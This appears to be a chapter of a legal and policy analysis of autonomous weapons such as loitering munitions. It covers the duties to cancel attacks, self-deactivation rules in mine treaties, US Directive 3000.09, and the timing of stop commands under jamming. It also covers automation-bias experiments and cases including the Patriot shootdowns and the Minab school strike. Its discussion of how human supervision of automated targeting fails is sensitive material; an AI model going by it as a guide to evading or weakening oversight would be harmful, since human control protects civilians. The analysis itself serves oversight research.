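One example is a loitering munition that circles over a few square kilometres for two hours, searching for people with rifles. It dives at the first one it detects unless an operator watching the video cancels the attack. Its hardware and software are the same in each of the settings below.

| | Front between two armies | Occupied territory | Rebellion at home | Strike on an armed group abroad |
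|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governing rules | Combat rules | Law-enforcement rules to keep order; combat rules in fighting with armed groups | Either set, depending on the fighting, control and certainty about the target | Combat rules if there is an armed conflict with the group; otherwise law-enforcement rules |
| If each use of force needs individual judgement | Constant supervision of each attack, within tight limits on place and time | A person decides on each shot; constant supervision in combat | A person decides on each shot; constant supervision in combat | Constant supervision in combat; otherwise a person decides on each shot |
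| If dignity requires a human choice | An operator who can intervene during the attack, if human rights law protects the target | An operator who can intervene during the attack | An operator who can intervene during the attack | An operator who can intervene during the attack, if human rights law protects the target |
| If people may decide in advance | An officer decides at launch | An officer decides at launch, but only for combat | An officer decides at launch, but only for combat | An officer decides at launch, if there is an armed conflict |
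| If the duty depends on control | Nothing beyond the combat rules | Somebody must first consider an arrest | Somebody must first consider an arrest where troops can reach the target | Usually nothing beyond the combat rules, because arrest is rarely possible |
| Main doubt | Whether the weapon can recognise surrender and wounds | When resistance becomes combat | Who is a fighter | Whether there is an armed conflict, and whether a human rights treaty applies |

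At the front, the weapon searches trenches in an area that civilians left long ago, so an officer can predict fairly well whom it will find. Human rights law adds little here to the rules on whom the army may attack, and the case for deciding at launch is at its strongest. The ICRC would still object to a weapon that targets people, and the operator's veto could save a soldier who drops his rifle in time.

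Six months later the same army occupies the town behind the trenches. Someone carrying a rifle may now be a local policeman, a hunter or a member of the resistance, and a patrol can question them. Using the munition to search for people with rifles would be unlawful on almost any view, because carrying a gun does not show that someone is about to kill. The operator's veto would not make this lawful, because the law-enforcement rules require a reason to fire, while the weapon fires unless the operator objects. If an organised group attacked the army's barracks, the combat rules could govern that fight, but someone would have to recognise when the fight began and ended.

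In a rebellion at home, both situations can arise close to each other. Over a mountain camp where everyone is a fighter, the munition works much as it did at the front. Releasing it with these settings over the district with 100 armed rebels and 900 armed farmers would be unlawful even under the combat rules. An operator might save some of the farmers, but only with information about the men on the screen that the software lacked. For ordinary use in such a district, only a human decision on each target looks defensible, and even that needs good intelligence.

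Cross-border fighting between states and armed groups is the hardest setting to classify. Bohrer, in *Divisions over Distinctions in Wartime International Law*, says it fits neither class neatly. The US Supreme Court classed parts of the American campaign against terrorism as non-international in 2006. But Brehm reports that most scholars think a military operation on another state's territory without its consent could also amount to an international conflict with that state. The intervening state might then be using the same munition in two conflicts at once, with different rules on how it must treat the people it captures.

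If the violence between the state and the group is not intense enough to count as an armed conflict, only the law-enforcement rules apply. They would almost never allow this weapon, because an army that sends it to wait two hours for somebody to appear is not responding to an imminent threat. The officer therefore has to decide before launch whether an armed conflict with the group exists, which cannot be determined from the munition's camera footage.

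## Shutdown, cancelled attacks and remote takeover

An attack that was lawful when an officer launched the weapon can become unlawful before the weapon strikes. A civilian bus may pull up beside a targeted tank, or a targeted fighter may throw down his rifle. Several rules of humanitarian law and human rights law apply between launch and strike, although their drafters were not thinking of weapons that choose their own targets.

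### Legal duties that continue after launch

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack when it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The Protocol binds its parties in international armed conflicts. The Red Cross study of customary law lists a similar duty as Rule 19 and treats it as binding in both international armed conflicts and civil wars. Custom matters because the United States never joined the Protocol, and because Additional Protocol II, which covers civil wars, has no such clause. The customary duty is slightly weaker because it requires a party to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack, a qualification absent from the treaty text.

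The words "becomes apparent" are hard to apply when nobody is in a position to notice. If a munition sends back no pictures, nobody may learn about the bus, and on a narrow reading the army has not broken the duty to cancel. When it ratified the Protocol in 1998, the United Kingdom declared that the duty covers only people with the "authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. Taken literally, this would let an army escape the duty by buying weapons that nobody can recall, which the negotiators almost certainly did not want.

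The ICRC avoids that result by extending the duty back to the weapon's design. It says attackers must keep gathering information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. A commander's advance instructions are not enough by themselves, because the duty to cancel continues. Designers must therefore let the user monitor the situation and deactivate the weapon in time. A commander choosing between two autonomous weapons may have to use the one that allows rapid deactivation.

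But if the user cannot intervene, the ICRC instead requires a mechanism that destroys or neutralises the weapon, and a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose. So even this demanding reading of existing law does not require every weapon to have an operator's off switch.

Protecting people who surrender raises the same problem, with less time to solve it. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of the fight, including anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender. In civil wars, Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions protects fighters who have laid down their arms, and customary law forbids attacking them.

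"Should recognise" is an objective test, so a commander cannot simply answer that the munition's software did not detect the raised hands. The commander could still rely on the words "in the circumstances", much as Wood relies on them for the pilot of a fast jet who cannot see that an enemy is wounded. That defence is weaker if surrenders were likely where the army sent the weapon and the weapon could not detect them.

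The philosopher Robert Sparrow asked in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) whether it would be ethical to deploy autonomous weapons that could not reliably recognise surrender. The title comes from the film *RoboCop*, in which a security robot orders a man to drop his gun and shoots him after he does, while technicians struggle to switch it off. Hitoshi Nasu, quoted in an ICRC footnote, goes further and argues that using weapons unable to identify and spare people who surrender would violate the legal ban on ordering that there be no survivors. This seems to go too far for most cases. An officer who sends such a weapon against a tank column has not ordered anyone to kill the crews who climb out, although the officer may have broken other rules.

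Under *McCann*, human rights law requires the authorities to plan and control an operation so as to minimise the use of lethal force as far as possible. The operation continues after a weapon is launched, so a court could treat the inability to recall a munition like the gendarmes' lack of shields and tear gas in *Güleç*, as an equipment gap that the authorities should have foreseen. This is an inference, because neither case involved a weapon that could be recalled after launch.

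These duties require attackers to stop in certain circumstances, or to prepare so that fewer people die, but none expressly requires an off switch. The case for one depends on what other measures would stop attacks or reduce deaths as required.

### Mines that must become harmless

Treaties on mines contain express rules about disabling a weapon. After the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, loose naval mines kept sinking neutral ships. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 therefore banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control. An anchored mine had to become harmless as soon as it broke loose, and a torpedo once it had missed its target.

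Loss of control was the trigger, so these rules did not oblige anyone to watch the mine or decide anything about a particular ship. An hour was a tolerable limit for an object that drifts with the current, but a munition flying at 50 metres per second can cover 180 kilometres in that time. A rule for such weapons would need a limit of minutes or seconds.

The 1996 protocol on mines, which applies in both international and non-international armed conflicts, requires anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves. No more than 10% of the activated mines may fail to do so within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that after 120 days no more than one in a thousand activated mines still works. Anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand must meet the same standard unless they are in a marked and fenced area that military personnel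 monitor.

The protocol is looser about scattered anti-vehicle mines. They need a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism only "to the extent feasible", and the backup must work when the mine no longer serves its military purpose. The ICRC uses almost the same formula for autonomous weapons that nobody can deactivate. This formula is weaker than a numerical limit, because an engineer can test whether 90% of a batch destroys itself within 30 days, whereas an army can usually find some military purpose for a weapon that is still searching for tanks.

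States have also set such a condition for a more modern autonomous weapon. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans most weapons that scatter small bombs. According to the ICRC, an exempt weapon must carry fewer than ten submunitions, and each must be designed to detect and engage a single target object and have electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features. Sensor-fused munitions work in roughly this way, and the ICRC counts them as autonomous weapons.

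All these mechanisms limit how long a weapon stays dangerous, but not whom it harms during that time. A mine with a timer that reliably disabled it after 30 days could still have taken Erkan Erol's leg on the second day. Most states eventually decided that timers and fences were not enough, and banned anti-personnel mines in 1997.

### Terminating engagements in American policy

Armies have since written rules for weapons that move and communicate. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is internal policy, not international law, and does not apply to mines. It requires autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot do this must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The controls must give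 trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating the weapon's functions.

The U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 version set only a time limit. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted it, later wrote a clause-by-clause commentary on the new wording. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on both time and geography. The commentary also notes a weaker testing requirement. Testing once had to "ensure" that weapons would behave in these ways, and now has to provide "sufficient confidence" that they will.

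The directive has a separate category for "operator-supervised" weapons, whose operators must be able to intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This standard is useful because it covers how quickly an operator can stop the weapon. However, the U.S. Department of Defense does not require every autonomous weapon to be operator-supervised. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against equipment such as missiles can skip a special review. Most other autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this review in an urgent case.

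Until 2023, a supervised weapon was exempt from the review only if it was located with the people it protected. Scharre explains that this gave people physical control, so they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The new text drops this condition for networked weapons that defend a base, so people may now be able to shut them down only through a communication link.

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement that the United States launched and dozens of states have endorsed, also mentions deactivation. The February 2023 version called on states to design military AI so that systems showing unintended behaviour could be disengaged or deactivated. The softer November version calls for appropriate safeguards, such as an ability to respond to unintended behaviour, for example by disengaging or deactivating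 the system.

These American texts deal mainly with weapons that malfunction or exceed their limits, whereas the duty to cancel concerns facts that change. A munition that dives at a man who has just raised his hands to surrender may be working as designed, within its permitted time and area. An operator could press the same button to stop the weapon in both cases, but a monitoring system that looks only for faults would not alert the operator to the surrender.

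The directive is under revision. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to rewrite it. The Small Wars Journal reports that the deadline was 90 days, ending in early September, and that the department must review the directive every year. A week after the memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) asked Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how the department would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

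### A stop that has to arrive within twelve seconds

Before an operator can stop an attack in response to a change in the situation, a sensor must detect that change. A camera fixed on a tank may miss a bus that comes from behind it. The data must then reach the operator, who has to understand it and decide what to do. Finally, the command must reach the weapon, and the weapon must enter a safe state.

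That last step is easy for a gun, which only has to stop firing. A munition that carries explosives can climb and circle, fly to an empty field or blow itself up in the air, but over a crowded street each of these may endanger somebody. Late aborts are still technically possible. AeroVironment, the American maker of the Switchblade loitering munition, advertises a "wave-off" function that lets the operator break off an attack and try again later.

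Suppose a loitering munition has selected a man with a rifle in an orchard. The munition is 600 metres away and flies at 50 metres per second, so it will hit him in 12 seconds. At that moment he throws down the rifle and raises his hands. The munition's pictures take one second to reach the operator, who needs four seconds to recognise the surrender and three to decide. The command to cancel the attack takes another second to reach the munition, so it arrives after nine seconds, when the munition is 150 metres from the man and has three seconds left to turn away.

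Suppose the same operator supervises another munition, 600 metres from a man on a nearby road who surrenders at the same instant as the man in the orchard. The operator deals with the orchard first, so the alert from the road goes unanswered for seven seconds. The times are illustrative.

| Seconds since the surrenders | Orchard | Road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pictures arrive and the operator starts to look | Pictures arrive and wait |
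| 5 | The operator recognises the surrender | The alert is still waiting |
| 8 | The operator orders a stop | The operator turns to this screen |
| 9 | The command arrives, 150 metres from the man | The operator is still studying the pictures |
| 12 | The munition has turned away | The munition hits the man as the operator recognises the surrender |
| 16 | | A stop command would have arrived |

The operator made no mistake and all the equipment worked. The army had simply given one person two weapons whose attacks could coincide.

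Even with a single munition, there is a distance within which nobody can stop it. In this example, it is 450 metres (nine seconds at 50 metres per second), plus the distance the munition needs to turn. If the man in the orchard surrenders when the munition is 400 metres away, he will still be killed. At twice the speed, the 450 metres becomes 900. Ordinary weapons also have a period when nobody can stop them. It lasts less than a second for most rifle shots and can last much longer for an artillery shell, but the law has never treated shells as unlawful for that reason. However, somebody has usually given the gunner a target, whereas the munition in this example found the man without being assigned him as a target.

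The delay would do much less harm if the munition had to circle until the operator approved the attack. Waiting would use seven seconds of battery power, but it wouldn't kill a man who was surrendering. It would also give a man who was not surrendering seven more seconds to shoot at somebody, so commanders may prefer a weapon that attacks unless they object.

### Jamming and the behaviour of a weapon that loses contact

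A stop command cannot reach a weapon if the enemy has cut the communications link. The U.S. Department of Defense lists jamming among the causes of weapon failure, along with poor communications and spoofing (feeding a system false signals). In Ukraine, both sides routinely jam radio and satellite signals along the front. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research organisation, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming was one of several causes, and the failure rate varied with the place and the pilots' skill.

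Unreliable communication links are a main reason why armies want autonomy. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research organisation, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. The drone no longer needs a stable link for the last part of its flight. Autonomy is therefore often most useful when nobody can call the weapon back.

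In many of these attacks, a pilot picks out a vehicle or a soldier, the software locks on, and the drone flies the remaining distance alone. The ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous just because it can lock on to a target that someone has already defined. But as with an autonomous weapon, it may be impossible to stop the attack. If the link fails and the soldier surrenders two seconds later, nobody can call off the drone.

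An army can keep its link to a drone despite radio jamming if the signal travels through a cable. Russian and Ukrainian forces fly some drones that trail a thin optical fibre for many kilometres, and radio jammers cannot interrupt the signal in the fibre. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break. The option still matters legally because the duties to take precautions and to cancel attacks depend on what is feasible, so an army that could have used a cable has less excuse for using a weapon it cannot contact.

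*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points out that certain systems are technically able to run fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because policy requires a person to select the targets. An army under heavy jamming could therefore remove that person by changing its policy, without needing a new weapon.

Somebody has to choose in advance what a weapon will do when it loses contact with its operators. Boulanin and colleagues class fail-safe mechanisms as limits on the weapon and supervision as human–machine interaction. The distinction is important because a fail-safe has to work when people can no longer interact with the weapon.

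If the gun at the army base stops firing whenever it loses contact with the control room, the shepherd is safer. But rebels with a jammer could disable the gun before an assault, unless the army connected it by cable. A munition in the air can stop only by coming down or exploding, so the army must consider beforehand who might be below.

Returning to a set place suits drones that can land. It preserves an expensive weapon and moves it away from people. But the drone has to navigate there, and an enemy who jams the control link may also jam satellite navigation. Many loitering munitions cannot land safely, so they may only be able to fly to an empty area and detonate.

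If a weapon continues its attack when jammed, jamming is pointless and the weapon keeps its military value, but no one can cancel the attack. The officer's judgement at launch then has to remain right until the last strike. That may be reasonable when a drone is ten seconds away from a tank that a person has chosen, but it is much harder to defend when a munition will search for another five hours. Such a munition should become harmless under the principle of the 1907 convention, because it is the nearest modern equivalent of a mine that has broken loose.

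A compromise is to let the weapon finish an attack on a target that a person selected before the link failed, but not select a new one. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 required this of semi-autonomous weapons carried by unmanned vehicles. The 2023 version has no equivalent clause. This may matter little in practice, because a weapon designed to pick new targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode, and the U.S. Department of Defense normally requires senior review of such weapons, although that review can approve a design that the 2012 rule prohibited.

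### Taking over the weapon

If a man throws down his rifle, an operator who can only shut the weapon down can do no more than leave him alone. An operator who can take over the munition remotely can steer it away, keep its camera on the man, warn him through a loudspeaker if it has one, and tell a patrol where to find him. The law-enforcement rules call for warnings and arrest before lethal force. Shutdown can only prevent the lethal force, but remote takeover also gives the operator some means of warning the man and having him arrested.

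In May 2023, near Bakhmut, a Russian soldier named Ruslan Anitin signalled with his hands to the Ukrainian drones pursuing him. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that year that the crew held fire and dropped a note telling him to follow a drone if he wanted to surrender. He followed it to the Ukrainian lines, where soldiers took him prisoner. People were already flying those drones, so nobody had to take over from a machine. If the weapon had been an autonomous munition with only an off switch, an operator could have stopped the attack but could not have guided him out of the battle.

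Taking over is harder than stopping because the operator has to understand more. Raised hands may be enough reason to press a stop button. To fly the weapon safely, the operator also needs to know where it is heading, what else is in the air and whether the man has comrades behind the wall. An operator who has been watching other screens will rarely be able to find this out in twelve seconds. It would make sense to break off the attack first and take control afterwards, which requires a weapon that can circle or hover.

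An enemy can exploit the channel that carries commands to a weapon. In 2009, American officials found that militants in Iraq had recorded live video from US drones with cheap commercial software, because the signal was not encrypted. The militants did not gain control of the aircraft, but an enemy who could send commands might redirect a munition at the soldiers who launched it or order it to stop. The US Department of Defense requires protection against tampering and cyberattack that is appropriate to the possible consequences. A weapon with no receiver avoids this danger after launch, but its own side cannot stop it either.

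Suppliers may also be able to shut weapons down. The Small Wars Journal reports that the June 2026 memorandum tells agencies to use contracts to bar vendors from disabling or degrading "mission-critical systems" without federal approval. This restriction makes sense because a company that could switch off an army's weapons in the middle of a battle would have power over the soldiers who relied on them. But if a supplier discovers a dangerous fault, the restriction could delay a shutdown until an official agrees.

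Remote takeover can also make it unclear who is responsible. Suppose an operator takes control of a diving munition, tries to turn it, and hits a family in the next field two seconds later. The officer who launched it may blame the operator's steering, and the operator may say that by then no one could have prevented the deaths. Armies can reduce this problem by recording when the operator took control and what the operator could see, and by making clear that whoever launched the munition remains responsible for the launch.

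### Whether a power to stop is a decision to use force

People often count a failure to stop something as a choice, as when an officer watches a soldier take aim at a prisoner and says nothing. A supervisor who can stop a munition at any moment is in a similar position, because the attack continues only as long as the supervisor allows it. Shany and Shereshevsky hold that an operator who can intervene during the attack preserves the human choice that dignity requires. Heyns could also imagine accepting an override that people had time to use.

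The power to veto an attack can protect the target better than a human decision to attack does. The pilot of a lock-on drone decides to attack a particular soldier but may then have no further control over the attack. The supervisor of an autonomous munition does not select the target but may be able to cancel the attack if the target surrenders at the last moment. A rule that required only a human decision would allow the drone and forbid the munition, even though a surrendering soldier might well be safer facing the munition.

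The comparison with the officer fails when the supervisor has not considered the target. In the timing example, the man on the road died because the operator was dealing with somebody else, not because anyone decided that he should die. Under a veto, an attack also goes ahead if the link fails or the operator is still deciding. In none of these cases has anyone judged that force is justified. Suppose an operator receives 100 alerts in a night and has time to assess 60. The other 40 attacks do not happen if the weapon needs approval, but they all go ahead unassessed if it needs only the absence of a veto.

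The two arrangements also differ for targets that the operator does assess. The operator needs a reason to think an attack is lawful before approving it, but needs a reason to think it is unlawful before vetoing it. If a man on the screen might be holding a rifle or a rake, a careful operator would probably not approve an attack on him, but might not feel sure enough to stop one already under way.

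*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) considers the reverse arrangement, in which software flags problems and a human decides. In August 2009, Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers through a 27-hour battle in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position, and Ramos authorised fire. It was the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still thinks a person should make the lethal decision in close ground combat, but accepts that software that combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. Even if the software missed a contradiction, a person would still judge whether to fire, though Ramos's own experience shows that this judgement can be wrong.

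The power to stop an attack therefore amounts to a decision only for targets the operator actually assessed while there was still time to act. Whether this is legally sufficient depends on which rules apply.

Under the law-enforcement rules, an operator's silence cannot establish that the particular person on the screen poses a threat to life. The gun at the prison camp or the border should not fire until a person has decided that it must, and it should stop if it loses contact. The hostage case discussed earlier is consistent with this, because in that case the police have already decided to shoot a particular man.

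Combat is different because Article 57(2)(b) requires people to stop attacks rather than approve them. A veto is a sensible way to carry out this duty, and the ICRC notes that operators of automatic defences for ships and vehicles already have one. Operators could not assess every incoming missile, and they don't need to, because missiles carry no people. It is more useful for them to intervene in other ways, such as suspending the whole system when a civilian aircraft comes too close.

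A veto over attacks on people is much less useful unless the army leaves time to use it. The ICRC warns that a technical feature such as self-deactivation does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions, and the same should hold for a stop button. In the orchard example, the army could require each munition to alert the operator at 1,000 metres instead of 600, which would leave 20 seconds. The operator could then deal with two simultaneous alerts, since the later command would arrive after 16 seconds and leave four for the munition to turn away. With three alerts, the last command would arrive after 23 seconds, which is too late. A commander can calculate this before launch, so one who still gives the operator three munitions will find it hard to argue afterwards that stopping the last of them was never feasible.

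## Whether human supervisors prevent wrongful killings

An operator who has time to stop an attack still has to notice that something is wrong with it. Psychologists have studied two ways in which people misjudge machines. One is automation bias, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. The other is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice although they have good reason to think it more reliable than their own judgement.

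An operator who trusts the gun too much could let it kill the shepherd at the fence because the software has labelled him a rebel. One who trusts it too little could ignore a correct "no weapon" label, take over and shoot him. Automation bias can also lead an operator to do nothing because the machine gave no warning, and a supervisor with a veto is especially prone to this.

### Experiments with aircraft and algorithms

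*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest relevant experiment, which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right.

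After advice from the algorithm, people with the least background in AI changed their answer about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most, so a little knowledge seems to produce the most deference. Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, because people who are bad at a task probably should take more advice. Participants who had failed every practice question switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

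*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, because members of the public do not supervise weapons. It compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. In only the trials where the advice was wrong, and after adjustment for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

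This is encouraging for armies, but it does not show that military training caused the difference. The cadets were also better at the task (77% correct in practice, compared with 52% for the civilians), and they took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians.

The cadets also switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, human or machine, as extensively tested. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible if the description is accurate, but in the experiment the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. An army that exaggerates its software's reliability could therefore mislead even careful officers.

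Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure probably overstates distrust. It is meant to include only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but the 516 trials counted for the cadets almost exactly match the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice. Many participants counted as rejecting correct advice may have kept their first answer because it was already right.

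When these experiments are applied to combat, the order of events matters more than the participants' age or rank. Every participant gave an answer before receiving the machine's input, whereas the operator of a loitering munition sees the target that the software has already chosen and may never form an independent view. The experiments also could not measure failures to act when the machine gave no alert, but an older flight-simulator study by Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) did. People with a very reliable but imperfect automated monitor missed events that it failed to flag, and did worse at monitoring than people without the aid.

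Reliable automation can make human supervision worse. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more errors from trusting automation too much when it was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A supervisor who has watched a gun identify 500 targets correctly may check the next identification less carefully.

Believing that another person is involved can have a similar effect. In Christopher Whyte's 2023 experiments on cyber conflict, technical expertise helped participants judge how credible an AI input was. But the benefit shrank when they thought a human was involved, and they became more willing to act on less information. Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg had studied security experts a year earlier, but they examined decisions in international crises, which are further from a weapon operator's work. None of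 these experiments put participants in danger or had them watch a screen through a night shift.

### The Patriot shootdowns and Iran Air Flight 655

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March, a battery misidentified a British Tornado as a missile and killed both crew members. Ten days later, the system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and Patriot missiles killed its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and got worse because units relied on the automated settings by default.

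The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and recommended giving them more control. That training made some sense for a mass missile attack, when operators have very little time. But in 2003 Iraq fired few missiles while allied aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, so even rare errors were dangerous, as with the tractors in the farmland example.

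An operator can also misunderstand what the machine is about to do. Scharre writes in *Army of None* that, before the second shootdown, an order went out to bring the launchers to "ready". The order was meant to prepare them, but the system was in automatic mode and fired.

The crew of the American warship *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's AEGIS combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The US Navy's inquiry found that crew members reported the aircraft descending towards them while the recorded data showed it climbing.

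These disasters prove that supervision can fail in both directions. They don't show how often it fails, because there is no wreck, and usually no public inquiry, when an operator correctly stops a Patriot from firing at a friendly aircraft.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Another UN document cited information that at least 168 people had died. It is well established that the school was hit and that most of the dead were children.

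Lotz (2026) reports in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* that the mission also found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States carried out the strike and failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander for the region, had told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. President Trump has denied knowing of any such evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted him in July as saying "I don't think it was us".

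Press accounts differ on which war crime the mission identified. Lotz names an indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes quotes a finding that the strike was directed at a civilian object. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) adds that the investigators thought US forces had acted recklessly.

Only press reports, most of them citing unnamed sources, describe what went wrong inside the targeting process, because the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry by late November, according to Newsweek. The Los Angeles Times reported that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a tool not linked to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises that report, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database.

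The role of AI in the strike is disputed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and other sources who said that human analysts had missed new walls, a separate entrance and public information about the school. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this error. But according to EconoTimes, people involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that the Maven Smart System, the American military's targeting software, had recommended the site from the outdated record, and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much.

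Both accounts can be true. The false information came from people, the software passed it on, and other people then trusted the result. Reviewers may also have assumed that if a target was on an official list, someone had already checked it, much as Whyte's participants settled for less information when they believed a human was involved.

Maven recommends targets and helps staff plan strikes, but according to published accounts, people approved the Minab strike. The attack was therefore not autonomous, and it is not evidence of how well an autonomous weapon would identify a school. It is a warning that human approval adds little protection if the person approving a strike sees the same outdated record as the software.

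Speed may have made this worse. The Decoder reports that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Kahn and colleagues note that before this war, an American unit using Maven needed twenty people to match a targeting cell that had more than two thousand in 2003. If twenty people reviewed 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift, each target would get less than ten minutes of one person's time. The staffing in February is not public. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also found that specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the school, and linked this partly to staff cuts.

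Central Command responded by tightening its procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This is reasonable, since software can compare a target list with current maps far faster than people can, but it also means the next reviewer has one more automated system to rely on.

### The case for leaving the machine alone

If people supervise weapons this badly, perhaps armies should stop relying on human supervisors. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller compare autonomous weapons with real soldiers, who may be exhausted, frightened, or angry about a friend's recent death. A machine does not lose attention through fatigue, shoot early out of fear, or seek revenge.

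In a US Army mental-health survey in Iraq in 2006, about one in ten soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians. Fewer than half of the soldiers agreed that all noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. If autonomous weapons spared even a small share of the civilians whom frightened or vengeful soldiers kill, an army that insisted on human decisions would be accepting more civilian deaths.

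Schwarz and Renic reply that humanitarian law was written for people with human abilities and limits, and that the law and its users are compatible because both are "flawed". Heller objects that they sometimes reject any comparison of humans with machines and at other times seem confident that machines would do worse. Heller is right that they need to choose, because tests could refute the claim that humans distinguish civilians better than machines do.

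An autonomous weapon feels no anger, but it can still carry out a commander's revenge on a village. It will not refuse the order, and it will apply loose targeting settings to everyone who comes into range.

There is little field evidence on how accurately machines identify targets. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, the software fell below 30%. A Ukrainian drone developer told the same outlet that automatic targeting misses more than half of targets because they are camouflaged. The Pentagon's figures are more than two years old, and AI has improved greatly since then. They also measure object recognition, which is easier than determining whether a man with a rifle is a fighter. The higher success rates reported for Ukrainian drones with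 autonomous navigation count hits, but not how many of the people hit were civilians.

### How a supervisor can make things worse

An operator who can only veto attacks presumably cannot cause additional wrongful ones. If the gun would kill ten civilians in a month and the operator saves one, nine die instead of ten. Heller's worry that operators will wrongly override the machine applies mainly when they block lawful attacks, which may lead to soldiers' deaths, or when they can also choose targets, as the crew of the *Vincennes* could.

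The exception is an army that relaxes its settings because a person is watching. Suppose an operator catches 60% of the software's mistakes.

| Arrangement | Fighters the gun selects | Civilians the gun selects | Civilians the operator saves | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict setting, no operator | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Strict setting, operator with a veto | 90 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Looser setting, operator with a veto | 95 | 30 | 18 | 12 |

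Although these numbers are invented, commanders face a real temptation to choose the looser setting. It finds five more fighters, and they can tell anyone who objects that a human checks every target. But even with a supervisor, the looser setting kills twelve civilians, more than the stricter setting would kill without one. An army should therefore show that the gun's settings would be acceptable without a supervisor before adding one.

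Official procedure can have the same effect. Early reports about Lavender, a database that Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected fighters, suggested that operators had only seconds to consider each person. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, training individual operators to be more sceptical would have changed little.

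### A trial that could settle the question

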